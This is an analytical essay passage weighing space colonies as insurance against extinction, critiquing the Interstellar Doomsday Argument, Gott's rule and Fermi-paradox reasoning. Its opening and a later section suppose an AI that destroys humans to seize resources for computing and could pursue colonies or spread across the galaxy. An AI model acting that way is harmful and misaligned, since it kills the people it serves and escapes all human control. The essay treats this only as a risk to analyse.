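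One commenter under the post argued that an AI could reach a colony uninvited, because a killer probe is much easier to send than a human colony. A present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. The author replied that an AI would need strange motives to hunt down isolated settlers, and that settlers who saw an attack coming from so far away would have the advantage. The commenter didn't think the motives were so strange, since an AI that would destroy people on Earth to use all available resources for computing would have the same reason to take a colony's.

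Isolation and distance might protect settlers from an AI that was weak or had no interest in them. Against one determined to reach them, they would need a powerful AI that reliably protected them, and to build it they would have to solve the safety problem that people on Earth had failed to solve. If they failed too, their own AI would endanger the colony. Settlers who gave up advanced technology would avoid that danger, but they couldn't defend themselves or, on Mars, produce the air they need to breathe.

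### A century against a few years

Even if distance could protect a finished settlement, there may not be time to build one. Gottlieb cites a study in which Cannon and Britt estimate that building a Martian colony able to feed a million people would take at least a hundred years. In his earlier paper, he thought a self-sufficient colony would probably take decades, and he cited an estimate that about 5,000 people could sustain a population over the long term. Some prominent forecasts from late 2026 put superhuman AI only years away.

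If those forecasts are roughly right, the first dangerous systems will arrive while any settlers on Mars still depend on Earth. The settlers would die when the supplies stopped, even if the AI never pursued them. If the forecasts were wrong by a factor of five, the colony would probably still not be self-sufficient in time.

A long enough pause in AI development would change this, but the pause itself would be keeping people alive in the meantime. Advanced AI might also help build a colony much faster, but humanity would already have taken the risk of creating it. So a settlement looks like poor insurance against the arrival of superhuman AI. It makes more sense against state risks such as asteroids, which will still be a threat in a hundred years.

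### Exporting conflict

In the abstract of "Space War and AI", his chapter in Masakowski's volume, Abney writes that conflicts in space will inevitably arise and that, without established governance, people may resolve them by force, as they typically have on new frontiers. He pays particular attention to technologies with both civilian and military uses.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose book on space expansion Gottlieb discusses, argues that a spacecraft that can push an asteroid away from Earth might also push one towards it, which bears directly on Abney's preferred use of robots. Gottlieb replies that a network of defences across the solar system could reach more asteroids, and reach them faster, than launches from Earth alone. The network might therefore reduce the risk of natural strikes by more than it increases the risk of deliberate ones, though nobody has good figures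 for either effect.

Distance affects war in two ways. The forum post argues that remote settlements would have little to fight about and great difficulty attacking each other, much as Bolivia and Bhutan don't go to war. But distance also makes settlements harder to govern. Gottlieb borrows an estimate, based on past empires, that a government can't function if messages take more than about three months to arrive. Mars is well within that limit, but a message to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, would take 4.2 years. The settlements with the best chance of surviving a disaster on Earth would therefore be too far away to govern.

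### Preventing disasters first

Baum, who works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, wants humanity to eventually settle space on an immense scale. But he thinks the main priority today should be to keep civilisation intact, because it faces many urgent threats and people can settle space later only if it survives. In the meantime he would support technologies that make settlement cheaper.

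A rough calculation supports him. Suppose that civilisation could last a billion years and that each century is worth about the same. Delaying settlement by a hundred years then loses one ten-millionth of the total. If the same effort, spent on preventing extinction, raised the chance of reaching that future by more than one in ten million, prevention would be better. The comparison changes if settlement is one of the most effective ways to prevent extinction, which nobody has yet shown.

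According to Gottlieb, anyone who claims we have a duty to settle Mars must defend a duty to prolong humanity, and then compare a colony's costs and benefits with those of alternatives such as reducing nuclear arsenals. They must also show that the duty to settle outweighs our other duties and binds people alive now, not just their descendants. Gottlieb's reply on cost is that space is inspiring, so some of the money for a colony would never have gone to prevention. Ord suggests that settlement might even increase total spending on reducing existential risk.

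However, the case for prevention is especially strong for AI. Research that makes the first powerful systems safe would protect people on every planet, whereas a colony might protect nobody. The choice between prevention and settlement is closer for asteroids and other lasting dangers. Gottlieb warns that waiting until an asteroid is on its way would be like waiting until you are dying to buy health insurance. Baum's advice to settle later is sound only if humanity will still be able to build a settlement when it decides to.

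## How soon does the Interstellar Doomsday Argument say humanity must act?

Abney thinks humanity may not have long to build a settlement. He bases this on what he calls the Interstellar Doomsday Argument, which uses the time since one of our spacecraft first reached interstellar space to estimate how much longer we will be a civilisation that sends robots there. In April 2025, he estimated between 122 days and 507 years.

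### Gott's rule

The arithmetic comes from the Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who set it out in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) and calls it the delta t argument. Suppose you come across something at a random moment in its existence. Call its present age *t*, and let *f* be the fraction of its existence that is already over. It will last *t*/*f* altogether, so the time remaining is

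*t*/*f* − *t* = *t* × (1 − *f*)/*f*

If *f*, the fraction of a thing's lifetime that has already passed, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, there is a 95% chance that it lies between 1/40 and 39/40. At 1/40 the future is 39 times as long as the past, and at 39/40 it is 1/39 as long. So there is a 95% chance that the thing will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its present age, *t*. The chance that it ends within the next *x* years is *x*/(*x* + *t*), which is one half when *x* equals *t*.

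Gott's best-known example is the Berlin Wall, which he first saw in 1969, when it was eight years old. In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom gives the 50% version of the rule, which puts the remaining lifetime between a third of the present age and three times it. For the Wall, that meant between about 2.7 and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

Abney derives the rule from Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, that each person should reason as if she were a random pick from all the observers in her reference class, the group she counts herself as belonging to. In his summary on Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher describes the people who will ever live as following a "normal pattern", but Gott's rule needs a uniform distribution. With a bell curve centred on the middle of a thing's life, people would seldom observe it near its beginning or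 end, and the factor of 39 would be much smaller.

The assumption is also about observers, whereas Abney's calculation counts years. The two agree only if roughly the same number of observers live in each year, so Bostrom counts births when he applies the rule to the human species. About 60 billion people have been born so far, so the rule predicts between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more. If an interstellar civilisation were going to grow, counting people would make Abney's estimate gloomier, because most of the civilisation's members would live late in its history and very few in its first 14 years.

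### Counting from Voyager

Abney counts from August 2012, when Voyager 1 entered interstellar space. In 2019, seven years into this period, Danaher calculated a range of 66 days to 273 years for the time remaining. Abney's 2025 figures use 13 years. By December 2026, about 14.3 years will have passed and the range will be 134 days to 557 years, with an even chance that the period ends within about 14 years. Each further year adds 39 years to the upper limit.

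The result depends heavily on where the clock starts:

| Counting from | Age in December 2026 | 95% range for the time left | Chance of ending within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager 1 entering interstellar space, 2012 | 14.3 years | 134 days to 557 years | about 87% |
| Voyager 1's launch, 1977 | 49 years | 1.3 to 1,920 years | about 67% |
| The first human spaceflight, 1961 | 66 years | 1.7 to 2,560 years | about 60% |
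| The origin of *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years | 7,700 to 11.7 million years | about 0.03% |

The rows concern different things, so they could all be right. But extinction would also end the space programme, so if the chance of extinction within a century is 0.03% and the chance that the interstellar period ends is 87%, people survive in nearly every case where it ends. They might lose interest in probes or run out of money for them. Haussler (2018), in *Odds for an enlightened rather than barren future*, makes a similar point about doomsday arguments in general. These arguments suggest that few future people will ponder humanity's fate as we do, which could be because people have changed rather than died out.

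Abney could reply that humanity survived for most of its history without nuclear weapons or AI, so its age is a poor guide to the next century. That seems right, but it relies on what we know about particular dangers, and once we use that knowledge, it isn't clear what Voyager's age adds.

Gott himself was more careful, setting a deadline for settling Mars but allowing that extinction could come much later. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) expected human spaceflight to end long before the species does. The programme was then 45 years old, so he gave it an even chance of lasting another 45 and urged governments to plant a self-supporting colony on Mars within that time. If they cut the funding first, people would be stuck on Earth and might not discover for many thousands of years how much this mattered.

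His plan was small, with 50 tons for each of eight settlers and another 101 tons for transport and emergency return vehicles. He calculated that 68 launches of a rocket NASA was then planning could deliver more than three times that total. At four children per couple, the eight settlers would become 8,000 in about 300 years.

### Is a recent milestone a random moment?

Gott doesn't apply his rule at weddings, because a guest is there to see the marriage begin. She can't treat the moment as a random one and predict that the marriage will end soon. The philosophers Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, explain the exception with a park full of geysers. If a tour bus takes you to watch a geyser start, its youth isn't evidence of how long it will run, because you would have seen a young geyser either way. If the bus happens to pass one that has just started,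 its youth is some evidence that geysers don't run for long.

Abney's choice of Voyager looks more like the wedding. He published the argument in 2017, five years after the crossing, and people tend to write about milestones while they are new. The milestone is also somewhat arbitrary, since Voyager 1 had been coasting outwards for decades and humanity gained no new ability on the day it crossed the boundary. Firsts occur every year, and the rule would predict that each will probably end soon. AI-planned drives on Mars, for example, were a year old in December 2026, so the rule gives an even chance that they will stop within another year. Hardly anyone would believe that, given how quickly AI is improving.

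*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves 2008) describes a dispute about dogs that raises the same problem. The physicist Caves had collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department, six of which were over ten years old. Gott's rule gave each of the six an even chance of reaching twice its age, so Caves offered to bet him $1,000 per dog that it would not, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and all six dogs had died by 2008. Gott replies that the rule works for a random dog or for all 24 together, but that the oldest and youngest dogs are "special by definition".

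This is a fair defence of the rule, but it weakens Abney's argument, because he has in effect applied the rule to something known to be at an early stage. Gott's successes are also mostly with groups whose members were at different stages. He tested the rule on the 313 national leaders in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared, and it was right for 295 of the 312 whose cases were settled. That doesn't make it reliable for a leader who has only just taken office. By the rule, a US president one week into the job would have a 97.5% chance of leaving within 39 weeks, yet only two of the presidents before Bill Clinton left that early.

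Caves says the trouble arises when we learn the thing's age. Let *S*(*t*) be the chance, judged beforehand, that something of this kind lasts at least *t* years. Once we know it has lasted *t* years, the chance that it lasts another *x* is *S*(*t* + *x*)/*S*(*t*). This matches Gott's rule for every *x* only if *S*(*t*) is proportional to 1/*t*, which means we have no idea whether such things last for days or for millennia. Caves accepts the rule in that situation. We know more than that about space programmes, which depend on budgets and on how long spacecraft keep working.

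### Häggström's criticism

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström attacks the better-known doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter devised and the philosopher John Leslie developed. Its premise is that a person picked at random from everyone who will ever live has a 5% chance of being among the first 5% born. If you are such a random person, and about 60 billion people have been born so far, there seems to be a 95% chance that the total will not exceed 1.2 trillion. With a stable population of 8 billion and lives of 80 years, humanity would reach that total in about 11,400 years.

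Häggström (2013), in *Statistisk signifikans och Armageddon*, finds the mistake in substituting 60 billion into the formula. The 5% described a random birth number drawn from a fixed total. After the substitution, the birth number is fixed and the total is treated as random, although nobody has said how likely the different totals were to begin with. This confuses the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. For example, Sweden's prime minister was bald when Häggström wrote, so a man picked at random was certain to be bald if he was the prime minister, but a bald man had only about one chance in 500,000 of being the prime minister. Abney makes the same substitution when he puts 13 years into Gott's rule.

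A significance test avoids this mistake. One could say that if the total were at least 1.2 trillion, a birth number as low as ours would have a probability of at most 5%. But Häggström points out that the usual guarantee behind such tests, that they wrongly reject a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, requires independent random samples. Everyone who runs this test today gets the same birth number. We may also not be typical. If people think of the doomsday argument only early in history and later generations move on to better ideas, everyone who uses it will badly underestimate the future. Lampton (2019), in *Doomsday*, also rejects the assumption that people and their ideas are spread uniformly, and concludes that the argument can't predict anything.

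The best way to repair the argument is to assign each possible total a prior probability, as Leslie does. Bostrom's example compares a total of 200 billion people with a total of 200 trillion, and gives the smaller total a prior probability of only 5%. Our birth number is a thousand times more probable if the total is 200 billion, because there are a thousand times fewer possible birth numbers. Bayes' theorem then raises the probability of the smaller total from 5% to about 98%. This calculation doesn't transpose conditional probabilities. Häggström objects to it on other grounds, according to Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom* (2016), which summarises his book *Here Be Dragons*. He doubts that we have good prior probabilities or that it is obvious how to update them, and complains that the calculation ignores all other evidence.

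The main difficulty is how to update. Olum, in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, argues that we should treat possible observers like actual ones. A history with 200 trillion people has a thousand times as many places for you to occupy as the smaller one, so your existence makes it a thousand times more probable relative to the smaller one. This exactly cancels the doomsday argument's shift, and the smaller total goes back to 5%. Philosophers haven't settled whether merely existing is evidence of this kind. Bostrom thinks the doomsday argument ultimately fails, but that people usually dismiss it for bad reasons.

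Monton and Kierland argue that a thing's present age is often evidence of how much longer it will last, though anyone who has better evidence should use it. This is a more modest claim, and their case for it is stronger. Someone who knew nothing about geysers, and found one that had been running for ten minutes and another that had been running for ten years, could reasonably expect the older one to last longer. On this view, Abney can say that interstellar probes are a newer and less secure achievement than, say, farming, but the view doesn't justify the 95% figure or give a date for extinction.

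### Why is the galaxy quiet?

Abney also finds reason for worry in the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 why we see no sign of other civilisations. In his slides, Abney estimates that the galaxy has about 40 billion Earthlike planets, which are on average two to three billion years older than ours. If even a few of them produced civilisations, some should have had plenty of time to get here.

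Self-copying spacecraft make it harder to argue that the distances are too great. A von Neumann probe would land on an asteroid or planet, build copies of itself from local material and send them on to other stars. The galaxy is roughly 100,000 light-years across, so a wave of probes advancing at 1/40 of the speed of light would cross it in about 4 million years, which Abney notes is less than 1/3,000 of the galaxy's age. Other estimates vary, but not enough to affect the argument. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) cites 650,000 years at a tenth of light speed. *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022), an editorial introducing four papers on the subject, mentions one figure of about a million years and another of 18 million for exploring a significant part of the galaxy.

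The economist Robin Hanson concluded that something must stop nearly all lifeless matter from giving rise to a civilisation that spreads, and he called it the Great Filter. It could lie in our past, if life or intelligence rarely begins. Abney fears it lies ahead and that every civilisation dies out soon after reaching our level of technology, a possibility he calls "Doom Soon". The Voyager probes would then be a bad sign, because they would show that we are close to the stage that no civilisation survives.

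There are several other explanations:

- **Life is rare.** On the Rare Earth hypothesis, some biological step almost never happens. Haussler also cites evidence that radiation from exploding stars and similar events kept intelligent life from evolving much earlier than it did here.
- **They are hiding.** On the zoo hypothesis, advanced civilisations have agreed not to contact primitive ones.
- **Nobody builds the probes.** One reader of Centauri Dreams asks what return anyone would get on a one-way machine, and another doubts that a probe could survive the journey and keep making good copies.

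An explanation that relies on what civilisations choose has to cover all of them, since a single one that launched probes could fill the galaxy. The astronomer David Kipping has extended the point to other galaxies. In his model, if only one star in 100 quadrillion had produced a wave of probes moving at a tenth of light speed, the probes would by now have filled half the universe. This counts against both the zoo hypothesis and Doom Soon. Haussler thinks it unlikely that every intelligent species would exterminate itself. If life is rare, or the journey is physically impossible, we can explain the absence of probes without assuming that every civilisation made the same choice or met the same end.

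AI is a particularly awkward candidate for the Filter because a system that killed its makers for their resources would have reason to use the rest of the galaxy's too, and we might expect to see the results. But an AI that killed its makers by accident and then broke down could leave nothing for us to see.

Suppose, though, that Abney is right and the Filter lies ahead. Some earlier civilisations presumably also thought of settling a second planet. If settlement reliably saved them, some should have lasted for millions of years and eventually spread. Either they ran out of time, or whatever killed them reached their colonies too. So the more we take the silence as evidence that we face extinction, the less confident we should be that settlement will prevent it. Settlement might still have saved some species, because we would not have noticed one living quietly on two planets, but it would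 have had to stay quiet for a very long time.

### What urgency survives?

Gottlieb cites an estimate that a large Martian colony would take a century or more. Under the rule, the chance that the interstellar period, counted from 2012, lasts that long is only about one in eight. Someone who took the other 87% as a forecast of extinction should therefore favour prevention, since the colony would probably come too late.

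The worry about funding is more convincing, and it doesn't depend on Gott's percentages. Societies do give up expensive projects, such as the Egyptian pyramids and Zheng He's voyages from China to Africa, which Gott mentions. The Apollo landings lasted less than four years. If a settlement is worth building, this is a reason to start while governments and companies still have the rockets, and to make it independent of Earth as early as possible. But it doesn't show how soon humanity needs one. Häggström thinks nuclear war and pandemics are better reasons for concern than an abstract argument, partly because we can do something about them. Any deadline would have to come from estimates of dangers like these, since Voyager's age doesn't help predict when, for example, the next large asteroid will arrive.
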